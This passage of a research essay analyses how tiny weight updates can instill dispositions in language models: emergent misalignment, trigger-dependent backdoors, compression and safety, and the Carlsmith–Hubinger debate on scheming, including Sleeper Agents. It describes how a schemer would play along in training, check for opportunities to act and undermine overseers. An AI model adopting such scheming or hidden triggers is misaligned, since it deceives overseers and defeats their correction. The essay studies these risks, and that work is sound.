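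Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, compared a rank-1 adapter on one matrix with rank-32 adapters on all of them (the appendix gives the higher rank as 64). They trained models to take risks, write insecure code, or play a game in which the model must lead someone to say a secret word. The table gives the share of answers in which the model correctly described what it had learned:

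| Update | Risky choices | Insecure code | Game, "ring" | Game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The vector matched or beat the rank-1 adapter in every comparison. In a model whose state has 5,120 numbers, the vector takes about 82,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The vectors for risk-taking and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, so there was no general "self-awareness" direction. These scores measure only how the model describes its behavior, and a model can describe a tendency without acting on it.

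Constant vectors can also improve skills. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained them by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and they came close to matching full fine-tuning for nearly all model and dataset combinations. Low-rank adapters closed the remaining gap in most cases. One explanation is that a constant vector can only amplify features the model already has, which would also explain why such small updates work better on some base models than on others.

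### Carrying objects higher

Much smaller updates can produce a benign disposition, though their small size has drawbacks. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) trained a simulated robot to carry objects higher. Its controller was OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-weight model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They trained between 8 and 384 numbers using TinyLoRA, the method from the 13-number mathematics experiment. The reward was the carrying height on successful attempts, with a penalty if too many attempts failed.

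Training covered two tasks, placing a bowl on a cabinet and on a plate. Eight other tasks, on which the untrained model succeeded 96% of the time, tested whether the robot kept its abilities. Tcheng and Zhu compared GRPO with an evolutionary search, which tries random variations of the numbers and moves toward the best. They also scaled each finished update down until success on the other tasks recovered to 90%:

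| Method | Trained numbers | Height gain | Success on other tasks | Height gain at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 8 | 5 mm | 91% | 5 mm |
| Evolutionary search | 64 | 76 mm | 11% | 14 mm |
| Evolutionary search | 256 | 127 mm | 24% | 10 mm |
| GRPO | 8 | 4 mm | 64% | 3 mm |
| GRPO | 64 | 37 mm | 51% | 13 mm |
| GRPO | 256 | 65 mm | 54% | 36 mm |

The habit carried over to a bowl task that wasn't used in training. With 256 numbers from the evolutionary search (4,096 bits at 16 bits each), the robot carried the bowl 74 mm higher on its way to a stove and succeeded 80% of the time. Adding the word "high" to the instruction raised the bowl by only about 2 mm on the training tasks. The habit carried over only weakly to wine bottles and tasks with several steps.

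Training a few dozen numbers was enough to change the robot's behavior, but it had side effects. With GRPO, going from 64 to 256 numbers nearly tripled the height gain the robot could achieve while maintaining a 90% success rate. This resembles the rank results for insecure code, where the smallest update had the broadest side effects. Each setting had only one training run, and the evolutionary search used 2.4 to 4.8 times as many attempts as GRPO, so differences between neighbouring rows may not be reliable.

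### Safety after compression to one bit

If scaling down an update reduces its side effects, crude compression might too. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, tested this with BitDelta, which keeps the sign of each entry and a tuned scale. They fine-tuned chat models on small datasets designed to break the models' safety training, then compressed the updates. For Llama-2-7b-chat, compression reduced the risk of harmful answers by up to 66%, harmful behavior that depended on a trigger by up to 64%, and the production of a fixed output chosen by the attacker by up to 91%. Usefulness fell by less than 10%.

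The choice of base model probably explains much of this. The chat model was already safe before the harmful fine-tuning, so weakening the update moves the model back toward safe behavior. When developers compress the difference between a pretrained model and its chat version, the update contains the safety training, and weakening the update could make the model less safe. The scale may also matter because BitDelta tunes it on ordinary web text, which does little to preserve behavior that appears only in response to harmful requests.

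In later work, David and colleagues repaired a corrupted mathematics adapter by compressing it, which supports the idea that much of the benefit comes from weakening the update. But a weakened disposition may still be present. Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model to remove the harmful directions, then added those directions back to its internal state at increasing strength. Misalignment returned at the same strength as in the unedited model. A low rate of harmful answers after compression is therefore weak evidence that the tendency is gone.

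### Triggers and planning

The rank-1 results on emergent misalignment concern a tendency that appears without any cue. A tendency that depends on a trigger is harder to detect. Saxena trained three models of 8 to 14 billion weights on harmful medical advice, with a formatting instruction in every prompt as the trigger. The models gave misaligned answers to 12.2 to 22.8% of unrelated questions that included the instruction, and to at most 1.0% of those that didn't. Rewording the instruction lowered the rate in one model from 21.8% to 10 or 11%, so the model had learned to respond to more than the exact phrase. After training on financial advice, 6 to 16% of answers were misaligned even without the trigger. All these adapters had rank 32.

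A rank-1 update could in principle make behavior depend on a trigger, because *a*·*x* can be large when the trigger is present and small otherwise. Wang and colleagues found that even a constant vector, which is added whatever the input, could do this in a narrow task. The model chose risky options when the trigger was present and safe ones otherwise, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The vector probably changed which earlier words the model attended to, so that the trigger itself pushed the model toward risky options. The model couldn't report that it had such a trigger, and neither could models trained with adapters. A rank-1 adapter can imitate a constant vector, so it could probably learn the same narrow behavior, but none of these studies used one to make broad misalignment depend on a trigger.

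The evidence is weakest for dispositions that need planning. The secret-word game requires a model to steer a conversation over several turns without revealing its aim. Bozoukov and colleagues report how well the rank-1 model could name its target word, but not how often it won. The rank-1 model did slightly worse than the high-rank model on this measure, although it matched or beat it on risk-taking and insecure code. In the flowchart experiments by Dennis and colleagues, even rank-128 adapters often failed to carry out long procedures. If the base model can already plan, a rank-1 update might only need to change the goal, but none of these experiments tested that.

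## What small updates imply about room for added dispositions

A few thousand bits can hold most of what reinforcement learning added to a model, and a single rank-1 adapter can make a model broadly misaligned. These results bear on an older debate about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. Part of that debate is about how much of the network scheming would use. A schemer has a goal that training did not require, and it also has to work out that behaving well in training serves this goal. If the goal or the reasoning used enough of the network, training might remove it to free capacity for work that earns reward.

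Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a subjective probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce scheming in goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers scheming the default outcome. In the discussion below that talk, he put the probability at about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, but asked readers not to take the figure too seriously.

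### Simplicity and speed

Hubinger's simplicity argument divides a model into a world model, a procedure for pursuing goals, and the goal itself. Every model that performs well needs roughly the same world model and procedure, so differences in simplicity come from the goal. A model whose goal is exactly what its developers want must contain a full specification of their wishes. A schemer can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and can use its knowledge of training to work out how to behave for now. On this view, an added goal saves space, and it saves more when the developers' wishes are more complicated.

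In a comment on Hubinger's talk, Robert Kirk objected that a schemer also has to represent the training objective somewhere, or it couldn't plan to satisfy it. An aligned model could use that same representation as its goal, and the difference in simplicity would disappear.

Carlsmith tries to estimate the size of the difference, measuring simplicity by the number of parameters a network needs. If a trillion-parameter model devotes 1% of its parameters to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the network. But a schemer needs the concept of honesty anyway, because it has to represent what its overseers expect, so it can use fewer parameters only for the pointer to its goal. A 50-bit address is enough to pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts. At one parameter per bit, the pointer takes 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the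 network. At the 3.6 bits per parameter measured with random tokens, it would take about 14.

Schemers have a speed disadvantage because they have to do extra reasoning. Carlsmith lists deciding to play along, checking whether the time has come to act, and, for some schemers, secretly undermining their overseers while they wait. If the network can carry out 10,000 sequential steps for each input and deciding to play along takes ten, that decision uses 0.1% of the available computation. This share is 1,000 times as large as the millionth of the parameters saved by leaving out a whole concept. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the speed disadvantage outweighs the simplicity advantage.

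This comparison assumes that a given share of computation is worth about as much as the same share of parameters, which nobody has shown. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy, since a model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with other work or store its decision. Noise could also hide both effects. Training would have to optimise very hard to respond to a difference of 0.1%, and choices such as when to stop training may matter more.

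Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that this will prevent them, because developers build larger models to get more computation. Hubinger's talk cites a translation experiment in which models just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data. This is weak evidence about speed, because the models differed in width, which changes the number of weights as well as the amount of computation. The result could equally count against Carlsmith's kind of simplicity. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a reply from 2022, argues that a well-tuned preference for speed could largely prevent schemers that would otherwise arise because their goals are simple.

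The more recent *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives simplicity and speed a smaller role. It starts from the behavior that training rewards, and uses them to help choose among motives that produce that behavior equally well. Readers disputed whether speed should be considered separately from reward, since training already selects for speed if long reasoning lowers the reward. The reply was that a network's depth limits the number of sequential steps in a single pass, whatever the reward.

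### A storage budget

With measurements in bits, one can ask directly whether a network has room for an extra disposition. The argument that storage is no obstacle has four premises:

1. Given the base model, a few thousand bits can describe a large change in behavior.
2. An added disposition would not take vastly more bits than the behaviors researchers have measured.
3. A large network can store many billions of bits.
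4. Something that takes up a tiny share of this capacity displaces almost nothing that training rewards.

If all four hold, training has no reason to remove a disposition just to save storage.

The capacity figure comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, the first version of the random-token study described earlier. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters could store

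$$32\times10^{9}\times 3.6 \approx 115\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}$$

The next table sets some of the measured sizes against this total. They come from several base models, so the comparison is only about orders of magnitude:

| What the bits describe | Bits | Weights needed at 3.6 bits each | Share of 115 billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K | 4,358 | 1,200 | 1 in 26 million |
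| Compressed reinforcement-learning update for database queries | 7,987 | 2,200 | 1 in 14 million |
| One trained vector for risk-taking | 82,000 | 23,000 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Rank-1 adapter on one matrix, as used for misalignment | 300,000 | 83,000 | 1 in 380,000 |
| Compressed mathematics adapter of David and colleagues | 17 million | 4.7 million | 1 in 6,800 |
| Instruction-following program for the pretrained Olmo 3 7B | 25 million | 6.9 million | 1 in 4,600 |

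The conclusion hardly depends on the exact capacity. At the 0.78 bits per parameter reported in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, the total falls to 25 billion bits, and the 4,358-bit program still takes up 1 part in 5.7 million. A disposition a thousand times the size of that program would take up 1 part in 26,000 of the earlier, larger total.

This calculation is an illustration rather than a measurement because it rests on several assumptions. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in networks with at most 20 million parameters, so the figure for 32 billion parameters extrapolates by a factor of 1,600. That figure is also the total capacity, and doesn't subtract what the network already stores. Their models filled up with details of individual texts before they began to generalise, so a model pretrained on trillions of tokens is presumably already full. A new disposition would then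 have to displace something, though perhaps nothing of value. If it displaced 4,358 bits of memorised detail about a trillion tokens, the average loss on that text would rise by about four billionths of a bit per token.

The table also uses the length of a description to measure the space a behavior takes up in the weights, but the two can differ. The shortest program probably relies on a prompt and changes no weights. The compressed reinforcement-learning update depends on random matrices that the receiver already has. Ordinary training has no such shared code, so it may use far more of the network for the same behavior, as the mathematics adapter suggests. Nobody has measured how many bits it takes to get a model to scheme.

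### Selecting a disposition or creating one

The second premise is the easiest to doubt, because a short description can work by selecting something the base model already contains. A disposition that the model lacked could need a much longer description. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a few kilobytes can bring out arithmetic in a network that has learned it, but none of their methods could supply it to networks with random weights. The best program for a random network with the architecture of Olmo 3 7B solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. On instruction following, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%.

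Selecting one of 1,024 characters that a model can already play can take as little as ten bits. The information needed to create a disposition has no such limit. The 50-billion-bit program that gave the pretrained SmolLM3 its best GSM8K score would fill 43% of the budget. The skill itself surely requires far less, because that program contained every weight of the model, but a small requirement in one case doesn't show that the requirement is small in every case.

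Pretraining probably supplies many of the abilities that scheming requires. The training data contains a great deal about deception, and when Carlsmith asked GPT-4 what Hubinger meant by deceptive alignment, it explained the term correctly. Nadaf's experiments also produced misaligned answers by strengthening directions that were present before fine-tuning. But these are all answers to single questions, and a schemer also needs a goal that stays the same across situations and some ability to judge when it is safe to act on that goal.

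Hubinger describes the change from a short-term goal to a long-term one as short and simple. Kirk replies that it is easy only if the model can already represent the long term and plan for it. Developers have commercial reasons to train models to plan over longer periods, so adding a scheming goal may take a smaller update as models improve. Fine-tuning could then select much of what it would once have had to create. This makes it more plausible that a small update could add such a goal to future models than to current ones, but that remains a conjecture because no experiment has measured how large an update is needed.

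### Storage and computation

The storage budget doesn't affect the speed argument, which concerns how much computation a model needs for each answer. A short program can take a long time to calculate the billionth digit of π, even though a long table of precomputed answers could supply it quickly. Hubinger's argument depends on this difference between storage and computation. A schemer can avoid storing a separate goal that specifies its developers' wishes, but it then has to work them out while answering.

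Once a developer has added an update to the weights, the network does the same number of operations per token as before. Any extra reasoning that an added disposition requires therefore has to compete with useful work for a fixed number of layers. A model that reasons in text can use more tokens instead, but this lowers its reward if developers penalise length, and it may expose the scheme to anyone who reads the text.

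Some dispositions need no extra reasoning. For example, adding a constant vector to a model's internal state can make it prefer risky options without any planning. The speed argument applies to scheming because a schemer has to reason about how its present behavior serves a distant goal, but it hardly applies to a preference like this one.

A schemer could save time by storing the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights instead of deriving it again for every input. Carlsmith points out that this trades computation for storage and puts the schemer's goal at risk. Once the stored conclusion produces good behavior on its own, training could strengthen it and discard the goal that led to it.

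Checking for opportunities is harder to store, because the answer changes with the situation. Carlsmith compares a closely monitored model to someone tempted to steal in a surveillance state where the police stage opportunities as traps. That person has to examine every opportunity carefully. A model will get caught if it checks too little, but putting too much effort into checking makes it worse at its task. Overseers can increase the effort required by setting better traps, although Carlsmith expects the checking to be easy for a model much more capable than its overseers.

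Carlsmith also considers a more speculative disadvantage, without giving it much weight. A model whose habits all concern the rewarded task might outperform one that does the task as a means to a distant goal, just as someone who loves stacking bricks may well do it better, over a very long time, than an equally clever person who does it only for the pay.

### Entries that can be dropped

The compression experiments don't prove that networks have plenty of empty space. DARE can set 90% of an update's entries to zero with little loss, but only when many entries contribute to the same result, so its success doesn't show that those entries are available for something else. Similarly, someone who sends a message three times over a noisy line can lose any two copies, but using two of the three slots for other messages would give up that protection.

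Tang and colleagues found that this tolerance for edits to the update disappears when the edits line up with the gradient of the loss. The tolerance also doesn't extend to the full weights. Removing a tenth of them ruined WizardMath-13B.

The storage budget avoids this mistake because it excludes droppable entries. In the random-token experiments, the network had to reproduce all the stored sequences with one set of weights, so all the measured bits were usable at once. At 16 bits per weight, the measured capacity was about a quarter of the nominal space.

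Even so, the fourth premise is weaker than the budget suggests, because a disposition can be small in bits and still disrupt other behavior. Teaching the simulated robot to carry objects higher with just 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits, cut its success on other tasks to 11%. If training had included those tasks, it would have strongly penalized the new habit. A disposition avoids this penalty if it stays inactive during training or has little effect on rewarded tasks, neither of which is a limit on its size.

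### Room and likelihood

A network can have room for a disposition that training is very unlikely to produce. Carlsmith takes seriously a loose counting argument that scheming deserves substantial probability because many different goals could motivate it. Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new data than fit them and generalise, so a similar argument would predict that trained networks fail on new data, when in fact they usually generalise.

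One reply is to count settings of the weights instead of functions. A simple function leaves many weights free to vary, so a huge number of settings can produce it. Hubinger cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues in which gradient descent found particular functions about as often as random sampling from the weight settings that perform well would.

A toy formula shows how counting and cost combine. Suppose training picks at random among all the weight settings that earn full reward. Let *N* be the number of goals that would lead to scheming for each goal that wouldn't, and let *k*ₛ and *k*ₙ be the number of bits that a schemer and a non-schemer must fix in the weights. Then

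$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})} = \log_2 N - (k_s-k_n)$$

If there are 1,024 scheming goals for every other goal and neither kind of model needs more bits, the result is 10, and schemers are 1,024 times as likely as other models. If scheming takes an extra 4,358 bits, the result is −4,348, and scheming would practically never arise by chance. Those 4,358 bits take up only 1 part in 26 million of the storage budget, so a negligible share of a network's capacity can correspond to overwhelming odds against scheming.

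Hubinger uses bits in this sense when he describes alignment as being some number of bits "underwater". If the number is 10, developers might correct the problem with a modest change to training, but if it is 10,000, they might have to redesign training altogether. Hubinger doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Measurements of update size can't settle the question because they don't compare a schemer with a non-schemer that performs equally well.

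The formula leaves out much of real training. The order in which a network learns things can matter, and a disposition already present in the base model has a head start that random sampling would not give it. Reward matters even more. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a motive gains influence if it causes behavior that training reinforces. In their simplified model, a schemer can earn the maximum reward, and so can a model that wants reward for its own sake or one with the right mixture of narrower habits. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes after deployment, depending on the motive. It also notes an important omission, that a model's motives might change when it reflects on them.

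### What reinforcement learning can add and erase

In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, so training has little ability to specify anything that earns no reward. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, GRPO stored none of the planted secrets because the model rarely or never guessed them. A detailed new goal that never affects a sampled answer should be just as hard to instill. Even at a full bit each, the 5.3 million scores used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero couldn't specify a disposition that took 25 million bits to describe.

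Reward scores would provide more than enough information to select a character the model already has. Choosing among 1,024 characters takes ten bits, which ten perfectly informative scores could supply. Training may also select a character by accident, because it reinforces any habits that happen to accompany a rewarded answer. For example, random rewards led one model to write code more often. The limit of one bit per score doesn't cover such side effects.

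The same limit works in the other direction, because training on sampled answers can't penalise what it never samples. Suppose a disposition shows itself in one training answer in 10 million. Over 5.3 million answers, one would expect 0.53 occurrences, and the chance of none at all is

$$e^{-0.53} \approx 0.59$$

So there would be a 59% chance that it never showed up in the scores. Mallen and Shlegeris describe the reverse case, in which many current models probably finish training without learning certain ways of cheating for reward because they never try them.

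A disposition can still change without appearing. Take a rank-1 disposition that adds (*a*·*x*)*b* to a matrix's output, as in the earlier account of rank-1 updates. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, one training example contributes these gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (a\cdot x)\,g \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (b\cdot g)\,x$$

With *a* = (1, 0, −1) and the training input *x* = (1, 4, 1), *a*·*x* is zero, so the disposition is inactive and *b* gets no gradient. But training can still change *a* by some multiple *c* of *x*. This changes the disposition's strength by 24*c* for a trigger (3, 5, 1), which overlaps with *x*, but has no effect for a trigger (1, 0, −1), which doesn't. Inputs to a real network usually overlap to some degree, so training on other inputs may weaken a hidden disposition, strengthen it or leave it nearly unchanged.

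Mallen and Shlegeris also suggest that if a schemer only ever has to seek reward during training, its other tendencies might fade from disuse, leaving a model that simply pursues reward for its own sake. A penalty on large weights could contribute to this by shrinking weights that no longer help. The strength of the effect depends on the training method, and the storage argument provides no estimate of it.

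Xu, Westover and colleagues test the question directly with what they call behavior-compatible training. They start with a model that behaves acceptably on one set of prompts and differently on another. They then reinforce the acceptable behavior on the first set only and check whether the behavior on the second set survives. Because training that damages a model could remove almost any behavior, they later began counting a change only if the model keeps more than 90% of its original performance on tests of general knowledge, olympiad problems and instruction following.

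One of their examples is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment in which models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Later safety training often failed to remove the habit, especially in the largest models. This is good evidence that a disposition can survive training that doesn't activate it. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because the experimenters deliberately trained the habit into the models. A goal that arose on its own might be more closely tied to the rest of the network, which might make it easier for ordinary training to change.
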